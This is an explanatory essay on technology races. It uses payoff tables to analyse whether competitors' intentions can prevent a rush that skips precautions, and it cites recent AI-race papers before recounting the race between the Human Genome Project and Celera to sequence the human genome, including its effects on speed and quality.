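# Technology races: how competition drives risky development, and whether intentions can stop it

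## What a technology race is, and three claims about intent

A technology race is a contest in which developers pursue the same advance and the first to achieve it gains more than those who achieve it later. Scientists, companies and governments have raced for nuclear weapons, drug patents and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In the late 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a company, Celera, raced to sequence human DNA. Economists have modeled such contests since the 1970s, mostly as races for a patent, and Cold War strategists studied arms races before that. Much of the interest in these races comes from the worry that competitive pressure will lead people to take risks they would not take without rivals, and that good intentions will not stop them.

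Suppose two companies are each designing an electric bicycle with a battery that charges in ten minutes. The first to reach the shops will sign up the large retailers and may hold the patent. The prize is whatever the first to arrive gains over the others. Before selling anything, each company can spend three months charging batteries in a laboratory to find out which ones catch fire. Precautions are tests, checks and safeguards like this, which lower the chance of harm or error but take time or money. The engineers at both companies would hate to burn down a customer's house, but their situation may well reward skipping the three months of testing. Intent is what a competitor wants to happen, as distinct from what its situation rewards.

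### Who competes, and for what

Individual scientists and inventors mostly win credit, and the jobs and grants that follow. Firms win profit through patents, early customers or influence over technical standards. States win security, or power over other states. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that these contests overlap. It lists standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage among the possible gains from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

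Prizes also differ in size. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where the winner has no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A patent on the only workable battery would be near 1, and a design that rivals can copy within a month would be near 0. If latecomers do better than the pioneer because they learn from its mistakes, there is no race in the sense used here, even if everyone is working hard.

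People can hurry even when the situation doesn't reward hurrying. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, pictures cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are all racing, but it is unclear whether any of them should want to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing by motive. On their definition, an actor races to AGI if the goal of getting there before others mainly drives its decisions about AI development. This identifies who is racing but leaves open whether the situation rewards them for it, and the argument about intent depends on whether it does.

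Speed also has benefits. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) counts the contest for the first Covid-19 vaccines as a technology race, and few people would have wanted that one to go slower for its own sake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to AGI, but they set out the case for speed: if AGI that does what its makers intend could cure diseases, then, all else being equal, it is better to have the cures sooner. So a finding that competition shortened a project by two years is not yet a finding of harm. One has to know what the developers gave up to save the two years, and who bears any added danger. (For AI, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that each company bears only part of the danger its own speed adds.)

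### Three claims that need different evidence

Warnings about technology races tend to run three claims together:

1. Competition makes development faster (the speed claim).
2. Competition pushes precautions below the level each competitor would choose alone (the precaution claim).
3. The outcome is the same whatever the competitors want (the intent claim).

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. The bicycle companies might respond to each other by hiring more engineers and keeping every test, so that they develop faster without giving up any precautions. Or they might both skip tests because their managers are careless, in which case competition isn't the cause and better managers would fix the problem.

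Evidence for the speed claim would be a developer who brings a date forward, or spends more, because a rival has appeared. This is hard to establish because rivals tend to appear when an advance becomes feasible, and work might have sped up then anyway. Evidence against the claim would be a sole developer who moves just as fast, or rivals who become discouraged and invest less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites economic research that suggests the second can happen. In that research, the relation between competition and innovation is an inverted U, so more competition helps innovation up to a point and then hurts it.

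The precaution claim depends on the words "would choose alone". A company that never cared about fires would skip the tests with or without a rival, so its conduct is no evidence either way. A test that managers had scheduled and then dropped after a rival's announcement would be good evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a strong version of the claim, that all the companies end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. Competitors who test as much as a lone developer would, or more, would count against the claim. They might do so because buyers may pay extra for a battery with a good record, or because a court may make the manufacturer pay for a fire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the result.

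The intent claim is the boldest of the three, and some people make it outright. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes the claim, quotes Hunter Ash on AI: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." One could test the claim by putting cautious and reckless managers in the same position, with the same rewards. If they make the same choices, the claim gains support.

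Laboratory games come close to this test. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The opponent's previous move predicted who chose unsafe development, but the players' measured attitudes to risk did not. This somewhat favors the intent claim, although an attitude to risk is not quite a wish about how things should turn out. However, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) played the same game with more extreme strategies than people did. Since the rewards were the same, this is evidence against the view that rewards alone determine behavior.

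The claim concerns the outcome, however, and one competitor's conduct may not affect it. A cautious company can run all its tests and still lose the market to a bolder one that sells an untested battery. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises two possibilities for advanced AI. The pressure may lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners, and developers who never cared about safety may build it first. Only the first possibility requires anyone to act against their own wishes.

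### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the intent claim precise. Its central idea here is the Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Competitors can get stuck in an equilibrium even when it is good for none of them.

Suppose each bicycle company can either be careful and finish its tests, or be fast and skip them. In each cell below, the first number is Company A's result and the second is Company B's. Higher numbers are better.

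| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A should go fast in either case, and so should B, since it faces the same payoffs. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. "Both fast" is the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome a careful company would gain by going fast.

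This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a later story in which a prosecutor separately invites two suspects to confess.

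Trust does not help the two companies. If A becomes certain that B will be careful, A no longer fears losing, but it is still tempted to win because going fast gets it 4 rather than 3. Going fast is also better for A at every other level of trust, if the numbers are treated as amounts and not just as a ranking. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B is careful. Being careful then gets A an average of 3*q*, while going fast gets it 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1, which is exactly 1 more whatever *q* is.

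The dilemma doesn't require greed either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the numbers can stand for any goals, including unselfish ones. Two charities, each convinced that its own vaccine would do the most good, could face the payoffs in this table.

Now suppose that, for each company, joint care is worth 4 instead of 3, and going fast alone is worth 3 instead of 4:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
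|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is fast, A should still go fast, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But if B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to hold back too. Philosophers often call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, "both careful" and "both fast", and both companies prefer the first.

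Here enough trust can make being careful the better choice. Being careful brings A an average of 4*q*, and going fast brings 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1, so being careful is better once *q* passes one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the encyclopedia's hunting version, a hare is worth 3 whether or not the other hunter also goes after hare, so a hunter should go after the stag only if the chance that the other will too is above three quarters. Two companies that both sincerely want to be careful can still both go fast, because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful.

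### How one game becomes the other

The two tables differ only in the value of joint care and the value of going fast alone, and the important difference is which of the two is larger. That can change even if the battery, the shops and the rival stay the same. If the owners come to care more about house fires, winning the market with an untested battery may no longer look better to them than sharing it with a tested one.

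Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this kind of change in stages. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each, a joint race is worth 2 to each, and racing alone is worth 4 to the racer and 0 to the other. They first lower the joint race to 1 because of the catastrophes it might cause, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This slightly overstates the change, because with a tie at 3, racing is still never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Raising joint restraint to 5, for the benefits of cooperation, finally gives each country a positive reason to hold back if the other does.

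Abraham and colleagues calculate the tipping point in a model of two countries. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of finishing first, but if either country accelerates, both face the harm from a more dangerous system. If first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, the country that does so gains 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. With a shared harm of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, but with a shared harm of 2, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

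Beliefs about danger can have the same effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race in which nothing happens if neither side builds a superintelligence, and a side that builds one alone either wins or loses control of it. For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of losing control is below 10 percent and a stag hunt if it is above 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also hold that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

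The intent claim is therefore true if it means only that, in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared wish that nobody would race is not enough to prevent the race. The stronger claim, that no change in what the competitors want could prevent it, is doubtful because a large enough change would mean they were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game people are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. If he was describing what his own company would do, that is the answer of someone in an assurance game. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone, since 3 is better than 1. To tell which game he was in, the interviewer would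 have to ask whether he would still pause if his company were free to carry on while its competitors paused.

Both tables also describe a single choice, but most races last for years. Abraham and colleagues note the standard result that if a prisoner's dilemma repeats for an unknown number of rounds, and the players care enough about the later ones, the threat of retaliation can keep both of them careful. They doubt that this applies straightforwardly to AGI, because its arrival ends the game. In their own version, restraint is easier to sustain when the game is unlikely to end in any given round and steady work is well rewarded in the meantime. A patent race ends in a similar way, because once one bicycle company holds the patent, the other has no next round in which to retaliate.

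## How the race to sequence the human genome unfolded

The Human Genome Project ran for more than seven years before a well-funded rival set out to sequence the whole genome. The project's leaders made plans both before and after the rival appeared, and several of them later explained why the plans changed. John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre, the project's British laboratory, gave one of the most detailed explanations in *The Common Thread* (2002). He strongly opposed a company controlling the genome. Craig Venter, the geneticist who led the rival company, put his side to Congress and reporters during the race.

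### Two ways to read a genome

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, called bases. Sequencing DNA means working out their order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, but the machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred at a time. Laboratories therefore broke the DNA into fragments, read each one, and used computers to piece the sequence together from the overlaps. Because the fragments came from random places, laboratories had to read the equivalent of the whole genome several times over to close most of the gaps.

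The public project made a map first. Its scientists grew copies of pieces of human DNA, each about 150,000 bases long, in bacteria. They worked out the order of these pieces, called clones, along each chromosome and chose a set that only just overlapped. Then they broke each clone into fragments of about 2,000 bases, read those, and reassembled the clone. People then closed the remaining gaps and corrected errors, much of it by hand, in a stage called finishing. Sulston puts finishing at half the cost or more.

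Venter proposed to skip the map. In his method, the whole-genome shotgun, a laboratory shreds all the DNA at once, reads the fragments, and has a computer assemble the genome. Venter and Hamilton Smith had used it on a bacterium with 1.8 million bases, according to an early 1999 article in Time magazine. Their result, published in 1995, was the first complete genome of a living organism.

Human DNA is harder to assemble because so much of it repeats. By Sulston's figures, repeats make up about 50 percent of human DNA, compared with about 2 percent of a typical bacterium's. If the same run of 5,000 bases appears in twenty places, a 500-base fragment from the middle of that run fits all twenty equally well. The computer may then join two stretches that really lie on different chromosomes, or it may leave a gap. Working clone by clone mostly avoids this, because a single clone is unlikely to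 contain more than one copy.

James Weber and Gene Myers had proposed the shotgun method for the human genome in 1996. Phil Green, a mathematician who wrote assembly software for the public project, published a rebuttal, and the project rejected the idea. Myers later joined Venter's company. Venter admitted that the method would leave gaps, but he pointed out to Time that the public project's method did too. If there were 50,000 gaps averaging 83 letters each, he said, his machines could close them in a day.

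### The project before it had a rival

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US Department of Energy launched the project in 1990, with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, later became the other large funder. The money also paid for maps, better machines, research on ethics, and sequencing the genomes of simpler species such as yeast and a roundworm. According to Time, the scientists thought they could go at their own pace because "there was no Hitler or Khrushchev who threatened to get there first."

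Some of the project's scientists already wanted to go faster. In September 1994, after visiting Sulston, Bob Waterston, who ran the project's laboratory in St. Louis, emailed him a plan to sequence the whole genome in five years, starting in 1996. They would begin with a draft that was 99.9 percent accurate, instead of 99.99 percent, and finish it later. Sulston liked the plan so much that he left the hospital in a wheelchair, five days after a motorcycle crash, to pitch it to the Wellcome Trust.

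Other scientists worried that nobody would bother to finish the genome once a draft existed, and that smaller laboratories would suffer if a few big ones took most of the money. Eric Lander, who ran a genome center at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, thought that laboratories should automate first and scale up later. In the end the Wellcome Trust paid for only a sixth of the genome, half of what Sulston had asked for. Mike Dexter, who later became the Trust's director, said that many people had seen no need to rush, and defended the decision by arguing that waiting two or three years would make the work better and cheaper.

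Waterston had thought of a fast draft more than three years before Venter's company existed, so the idea can't have come from the company. If Dexter and Lander were right about costs and automation, the project might well have sped up around 1998 anyway. But the company could have changed how willing the funders and the other laboratories were to go along with a fast draft. Even the 1994 plan was partly a response to competition, because Sulston and Waterston were already worried about companies building private databases of gene fragments.

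### The Bermuda Principles

The dispute over who could own genes was even older. In 1991, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023), the NIH filed for patents on 337 gene fragments that Venter had sequenced while working there. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran the NIH's genome program and called the patents "sheer lunacy." The NIH's director fired him in 1992, partly over this dispute, according to *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics* (Donohue and Love, 2026). Venter left the same year to start his own institute, and the NIH eventually withdrew the applications.

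In February 1996 the leaders of the public laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed that large laboratories would release all their human sequence into the public domain daily. The US funders' 1992 rule had allowed laboratories to wait six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to the biologists who studied the roundworm, including Sulston and Waterston. For them it was mainly practical, because it let laboratories check one another's work and coordinate who was doing what. With human DNA, there was also a worry that gene patents would hold back research.

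Not everyone who agreed to the Bermuda Principles shared these reasons. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that adoption also depended on the influence of the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. Germany, Japan and France had existing or planned data policies that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. The funders finished writing the principles into formal policy in early 1998, a few months before Venter's announcement.

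### A rival with 230 machines

On May 8, 1998, news spread that Venter would head a new company, later named Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, which owned the maker of the sequencing machines used by almost every genome laboratory, provided about $300 million. Celera was to get 230 machines of a new model that could read 96 samples at a time. Celera promised a "substantially complete" genome in 2001, four years before the public target. Its genome would be less complete than the public one, however, because Celera did not plan to do the slow work of closing gaps by hand.

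Celera planned to make money by selling genomic information and software to analyze it. Venter said it would release its sequence every three months and patent only a few hundred genes. In June 1998 he told a congressional committee, "Our actions will make the human genome unpatentable." Public scientists objected that quarterly release broke the Bermuda Principles. Kabata and Thaldar quote his reply that a company didn't have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never." He also argued that the public project was spending scarce money on a cumbersome method that needed "armies of scientists," according to Nature's editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020).

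Venter suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. Watson said this was "like asking them to walk into the sea and drown."

Perkin-Elmer stood to gain even if Celera lost. If the public project gave up, Celera might own the only complete human sequence. If the public project fought back, it would have to buy the new machines from Perkin-Elmer at $300,000 each. Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, Tony White, later told Forbes, "The day after we announced Celera, we set off an arms race." By Sulston's account, the machine business reported more than $1 billion in sales the following year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP* adds that public research had pioneered the idea behind the machine's optical system, so taxpayers had helped to develop the machines that the public project was buying.

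### The public side responds

The NIH publicly welcomed the news, but the heads of the public laboratories were privately afraid that Congress would stop funding them. The New York Times had already asked why Congress should keep paying if the company was going to finish first. The project was halfway through its schedule and had finished only 3 percent of the genome. Sulston points out that this was deliberate, because the project had spent its early years on smaller genomes and better methods, but that was hard to explain to reporters. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, feared that a Republican Congress would readily believe that a company could do the job better.

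The Wellcome Trust responded first. On May 13, five days after the news broke, Sulston asked its governors to double the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third. They agreed the same day, although Michael Morgan, who handled the matter at the Trust, had worried that they would see no reason to pay for something a company was going to do anyway. Two days later Morgan announced the money to a packed hall of genome scientists in New York State and said the Trust was prepared to fight gene patents in court. The crowd gave him a standing ovation.

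Sulston had prepared the request for more money long before he heard of Venter's plans, so the rivalry did not prompt it. But he told the governors that the company made a strong public presence crucial. They may have agreed more readily because of this, though nobody can know what they would have decided otherwise.

The change of strategy is better evidence. The scientists who met in New York State that week disagreed about how to proceed. Lander and others wanted to produce sequence as fast as possible and finish it later. Many people in Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories wanted to keep finishing each piece as they sequenced it. Waterston's group disliked the idea of changing, but they also feared that Venter would use the project's "slow progress" against it politically if they kept to their old pace. Rick Wilson, a member of the group, called it a "lose-lose situation."

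The leaders met again at the end of May at Airlie House, a conference center in Virginia. Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, said the American laboratories might get a lot more money, but only if everyone agreed on a strategy. Most of the leaders agreed to produce a draft sequence, reading each clone perhaps three times instead of the usual six, and to speed up the finished sequence as well. Green and Richard Durbin of the Sanger Centre objected.

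Some leaders could respond to the competition without acting against their scientific judgment. Sulston writes that he and Waterston were "fairly comfortable" with a draft, because they had always released unfinished data on the roundworm. Their colleagues disliked it most, including Durbin and Jane Rogers, who ran sequencing at the Sanger Centre. They went along with it, fearing for the project's funding and for public access to the genome. Everyone still meant to reach 99.99 percent accuracy in the end.

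In September 1998 Collins announced that the Human Genome Project would produce a draft of more than 90 percent of the genome by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. Smaglik noted in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* that scientists who had said it wasn't a race had now set roughly the same deadline as Celera for a draft.

Mark Guyer, an assistant director of the NIH's genome institute, told Time that the draft "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement." This is strong evidence that competition sped up the project, since Guyer helped to run it and had no obvious reason to credit a rival. Collins gave another reason: scientists who used the data had said they could often manage with less accuracy. Both reasons can be true, but users could have said the same in 1995, when no rival was threatening the project's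 budget.

### Racing one's own allies

The public laboratories were also competing with one another. In the fall of 1998, Lander wanted to sequence clones at random instead of waiting for maps. Sulston thought this would let the big American laboratories grab territory from everyone else. He sent Collins an angry email with the subject line "Friendly fire" and copied the other laboratory heads. He admits he was partly defending his own laboratory's share. In December, the laboratory heads agreed that Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories would supply mapped clones to the others. Donohue and Love report that the overall strategy did not change significantly and that none of the major laboratories left.

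The schedule sped up again in February 1999, when the five biggest laboratories met in Houston. Collins now wanted the draft within little more than a year. Waterston, who had just learned that he had cancer and was taking part by telephone, doubted that they could do it. The existing method had already finished about 15 percent of the genome and could reach about half by the end of 2000, and he was afraid of throwing that progress away. Sulston knew that many of his own colleagues would agree with Waterston, but he sided with Collins. He thought a draft would be useful to biologists and would keep the sequence itself from being patented. Waterston changed his mind the same day.

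In March they announced a new target of spring 2000. The NIH gave $81.6 million to just three American laboratories, and the smaller ones learned they would have to wait for another round. Some of the foreign partners felt the project had dropped them. André Rosenthal, who had fought to get the German government to accept free data release, told Science that the announcement gave the impression his group wasn't needed. The Sanger Centre had to triple its output in less than a year. For much of 1999 it fell behind its targets, and its computers crashed repeatedly for almost a month.

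Sulston says that not all five laboratories cared about beating Celera. But some did, and the others had to keep up or lose parts of the genome to faster laboratories. This supports a limited version of the intent claim, since a laboratory with no wish to race Celera would still have had to hurry. However, the pressure came from its own partners, who were dividing the work by agreement. They could in principle have agreed to guarantee each laboratory its share, and the December deal had partly done this.

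Sulston's aim was to stop anyone from owning the genome, not to win the race. He writes that he would have welcomed Celera's data at any time if there were no restrictions on who could use it. He needed speed only because he expected Celera to restrict access if it finished first.

### Attempts to cooperate

Cooperation had worked for the fruit fly, *Drosophila*. In May 1998 Venter offered to sequence its genome together with Gerry Rubin, who already had public money to do it. Rubin accepted at once, on condition that all the data went into the public database. "Anyone who wants to help finish Drosophila is my friend," he recalled saying. Celera did the sequencing between May and September 1999 and, under some pressure from Rubin, kept its promise. The project tested Celera's method and earned the company a good deal of credit, and the fly data were worth much less to it than human data.

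A deal on the human genome was harder to reach. In late 1998 the Department of Energy drafted an agreement for Celera to work with its laboratory on three human chromosomes. The other public laboratories found out and made the department withdraw, because the terms broke the Bermuda Principles. In 1999 Lander spent months discussing a wider deal with Celera, because he wanted to end the public fighting and get the data into the public domain. He proposed that the two sides merge their data, publish together, and let anyone use the result.

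Celera and the public project met on December 29, 1999. White led for Celera, and Waterston said White's question was, "is this going to make us any money?" According to Sulston, who wasn't there but talked to people who were, White wanted to bar other companies from using the merged data commercially for three to five years. Collins would consider six months to a year. Celera also wanted the public laboratories to stop producing and releasing their own data once there was enough to assemble a draft.

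White had reason to ask, because Celera meant to sell access to its database, and subscribers would have little incentive to pay if anyone could copy and resell it. The Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000) quotes Martin Bobrow, one of the public negotiators, as saying that Celera's terms amounted to "an effective monopoly over the human genome." A delay long enough to protect Celera's business would have defeated the purpose of the public project.

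The talks ended badly. Collins tried for two months to reach Venter. On February 28, 2000, the public negotiators sent Venter a confidential letter that set out their differences and gave him until March 6 to reply. The Wellcome Trust leaked it to the press the weekend before the deadline. In The Guardian, Martinson (2000) quotes Venter calling the leak "a low-life thing to do" and White calling it "slimy." Venter said he still wanted to cooperate but needed to be sure other companies couldn't repackage and sell Celera's data.

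The archives contain many documents about serious efforts by both sides to work together, and Donohue and Love argue that these contradict the popular story of a public hero and a private villain. Donohue was for years the historian of the NIH's genome institute, and the book concentrates on the American side, so it may be sympathetic to Collins's diplomacy. But Sulston's memoir supports the point, even though he had no sympathy for Celera. He describes repeated American attempts to reach a deal, and a 1998 phone call in which Venter and a colleague asked him to join them and he hesitated briefly before saying no.

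### Share prices and a political truce

Celera had a strong reason to announce progress early. In January 2000 it said it had 90 percent of the genome, a figure that included the public project's data. Its share price rose from $186 to $258 on the news. It had been around $40 the previous autumn. Celera then raised almost $1 billion in a share sale just before the letter leaked. The company also said it would read the genome only four times over, instead of ten, and Nature's reporters concluded that it would need the public map to put its own fragments in order. Donohue and Love note that people still dispute how much Celera relied on public data.

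In mid-March US president Bill Clinton and British prime minister Tony Blair said in a joint statement that the human sequence should be freely available to all researchers. Dexter had begun lobbying for this more than a year earlier, so the statement wasn't a response to the failed talks. The statement had no legal force and explicitly supported patents on genetic inventions. But that morning CBS Radio News reported that the two leaders had agreed to ban patents on individual genes. Ten biotechnology companies lost $30 billion in market value in a day. The wider technology market recovered almost at once, though shares in companies like Celera stayed well below their peak for some time.

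By then Clinton was tired of the quarrel. "Fix it," he wrote to his science adviser, "make these guys work together." In early May Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy invited Collins and Venter to his house for beer and pizza. After a few more meetings they agreed to announce their drafts together, to publish at the same time, and to stop disparaging each other. The editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* gives much of the credit to Lander as well.

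The announcement took place on June 26, 2000, with Clinton, Collins and Venter at the White House and Blair on a video link. The White House chose the date because Clinton and Blair were both free that day. Sulston writes that neither side was really ready and that "we were just a bunch of phonies." It wasn't clear that the public project had reached its 90 percent target, and nobody outside Celera had seen Celera's data.

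The truce settled who would get the credit but did not resolve the disagreement over data. The two sides published separately in February 2001, the public project in Nature and Celera in Science. Kabata and Thaldar note that Celera kept some restrictions on access to its sequence.

The public laboratories kept working on their sequence and declared it complete in 2003, as Collins had promised in 1998. They had agreed beforehand to leave out some densely packed regions that were very hard to sequence, and the rest still had a few hundred gaps in 2004. Another group of scientists published the first human sequence without gaps in 2022.

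## What the genome race gained and what it cost

The public project declared the human genome complete in 2003, two years ahead of its original deadline. The race saved two years if the project would otherwise have finished on time and Celera caused the whole change, but both assumptions are uncertain. Venter, in his *Prepared Statement* to Congress in 2000, said that even scientists inside the project had worried that 2005 was optimistic. If they were right, the gain was larger. But the project had beaten its own plans before, so it might have finished early without Celera. Patrinos told Congress that its managers had updated their first five-year plan in 1993 because the work was going faster than expected, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998).

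### How much sooner the sequence arrived

Simple before-and-after comparisons make Celera's effect look enormous. Zerbino, Frankish and Flicek (2020), in *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, write that the project had sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome in 11 years before competition from Celera spurred it on. In *Life Will Never Be the Same*, a conference report, Strivens (2000) writes that 85 percent was in draft by May 2000. The increase was about 70 percentage points in 15 months.

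But the slow start was mostly deliberate. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe American pilot grants from the mid-1990s that aimed to finish only about 3 percent of the human genome before a larger scale-up, and the project had finished 3 percent when Venter made his announcement. The 15 and 85 percent figures also measure different things, because the 15 percent was finished sequence, while most of the 85 percent was rough draft.

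Several things would have sped up the work without Celera. Perkin-Elmer made its money by selling sequencing machines, so it would have offered the new model to the public laboratories anyway, and a competitor, Amersham, sold a similar one. In June 1998 Patrinos testified that the project was just entering its high-volume phase, thanks to better machines and software. The NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, later credited the doubling of the whole NIH budget with a "dramatic increase in the pace" of the project.

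The people involved disagree about how much Celera added. Collins wrote in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001) that competition was an extra incentive, but that it would be "misguided" to think the advances would not have happened otherwise. Venter said that without Celera the project would have delayed for several more years. Each was defending his own organization. Guyer had told *Time* that there would have been no draft without Celera, but he later told *Genome Biology* (2001) that his institute didn't consider the previous two years a race. His earlier remark is probably more candid, because the two sides had made peace by the time he made the later one.

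Much of the time saved came from accepting a rougher product. Before the Houston meeting in February 1999, Collins estimated that the five biggest laboratories could soon produce up to 36 million reads a year. At 500 bases per read and a 75 percent success rate, that would yield 13.5 billion bases a year, enough to cover the genome four and a half times. A draft needed coverage of four to five times, so a year of sequencing would be enough. Doubling the coverage would have taken the same laboratories twice as long, and closing gaps by hand would have added more time.

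Waterston's forecast at that meeting allows a rough estimate of how long the work would have taken without the switch to a draft. He expected the existing method to finish about half the genome by the end of 2000, at a pace of roughly 19 percentage points a year. At that rate it would have reached 90 percent in early 2003, two and a half years after the draft reached about the same level in mid-2000. The real gap may be smaller, because the laboratories' output was growing and they would probably have beaten a steady rate, or larger, because Waterston's forecast already included money that the fear of Celera had helped to raise.

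The race probably gave biologists a rough draft of most of the genome one to three years sooner. It is much less clear whether they got the finished version sooner. Waterston forecast that the old method would also have been nearly done by 2003, and the project's finishing two years ahead of its original deadline may be due more to machines and budgets than to the draft.

### What the rush did to quality

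The geneticist Evan Eichler studies duplications, long stretches of DNA that occur in several almost identical copies. In 1998 the NIH asked him how useful a draft of the genome would be. He told Gitschier (2008), in *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, that he had warned that a draft "would mess up duplications completely," and could tell right away that it didn't matter. When he analyzed the first assembled drafts in 2000, about 20 percent of the genome appeared to consist of duplications, but about 90 percent of these were false.

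Eichler solved the problem by using both sides' data. If a stretch of a public clone matched far more of Celera's random reads than usual, that stretch probably occurred in several places in the genome. His group had a reliable map of the duplications by 2002. Having two projects with different methods helped, though he remembers phone calls warning him to be careful about collaborating with both.

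Green, whose software the public laboratories used, thought the draft was a mistake. He told *University of Washington Magazine*, in "Science at a crossroads with Human Genome Project," that changing strategy had wasted money for little benefit and that he would have waited for a "clean final sequence." He also worried that scientists would lose interest in finishing because the remaining work would look like a "mop-up operation." His colleague Maynard Olson regretted the "breathlessness" Celera had brought but pointed out that people were already using the draft data.

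Finishing did slow down. By Celera's count, only a fifth of the public data was finished in September 2000. The public project's own figure for its February 2001 paper was about a third, while Waterston had expected half.

Celera's method had critics too. In 1998 Olson, who also advised the public project, predicted "catastrophic failure" when Celera tried to assemble its fragments, with "over 100,000 serious gaps," as Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld. Venter expected fewer than 5,000 pieces, separated by tiny gaps.

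On a simple count, Olson was right. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, a 2002 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), Waterston, Lander and Sulston pointed out that Celera's whole-genome assembly came in about 119,000 separate pieces. But Venter's forecast assumed that Celera would read the genome ten times over, and it stopped at about five. Most of the pieces were also very small. Those longer than 30,000 bases held about 80 percent of the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most of the genes.

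Waterston and colleagues made a more serious charge, that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. In *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's scientists had said openly that they cut the public data into 550-base segments and combined these with their own reads. The critics objected because each segment overlapped the next by half its length, with no gaps. This was like cutting two copies of a sentence into strips so that every strip from one copy covers a cut in the other. Anyone could reassemble the sentence by matching the words, without having seen the original.

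Waterston and colleagues tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. They cut it into evenly overlapping segments that covered it twice, and had a computer reassemble them. Half of the reassembled sequence was in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With the same number of segments from random places, that length fell to around 2,000 bases. It was still only 11,000 when random segments covered the chromosome five times, about as deeply as Celera had read the genome. The team concluded that Celera's assembly had kept most of the information in the public one.

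Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that the test was too easy. Chromosome 22 is about 1 percent of the genome, so a computer assembling the whole genome has to handle about a hundred times as many copies of each repeat. The public data also contained errors, so the computer had to accept overlaps that were only 94 percent identical. When they repeated the test, allowing imperfect matches and including the rest of the public data, the figure for chromosome 22 fell to about 20,000. They argued that the large-scale order came from Celera's 27 million reads, which it had made in pairs a known distance apart.

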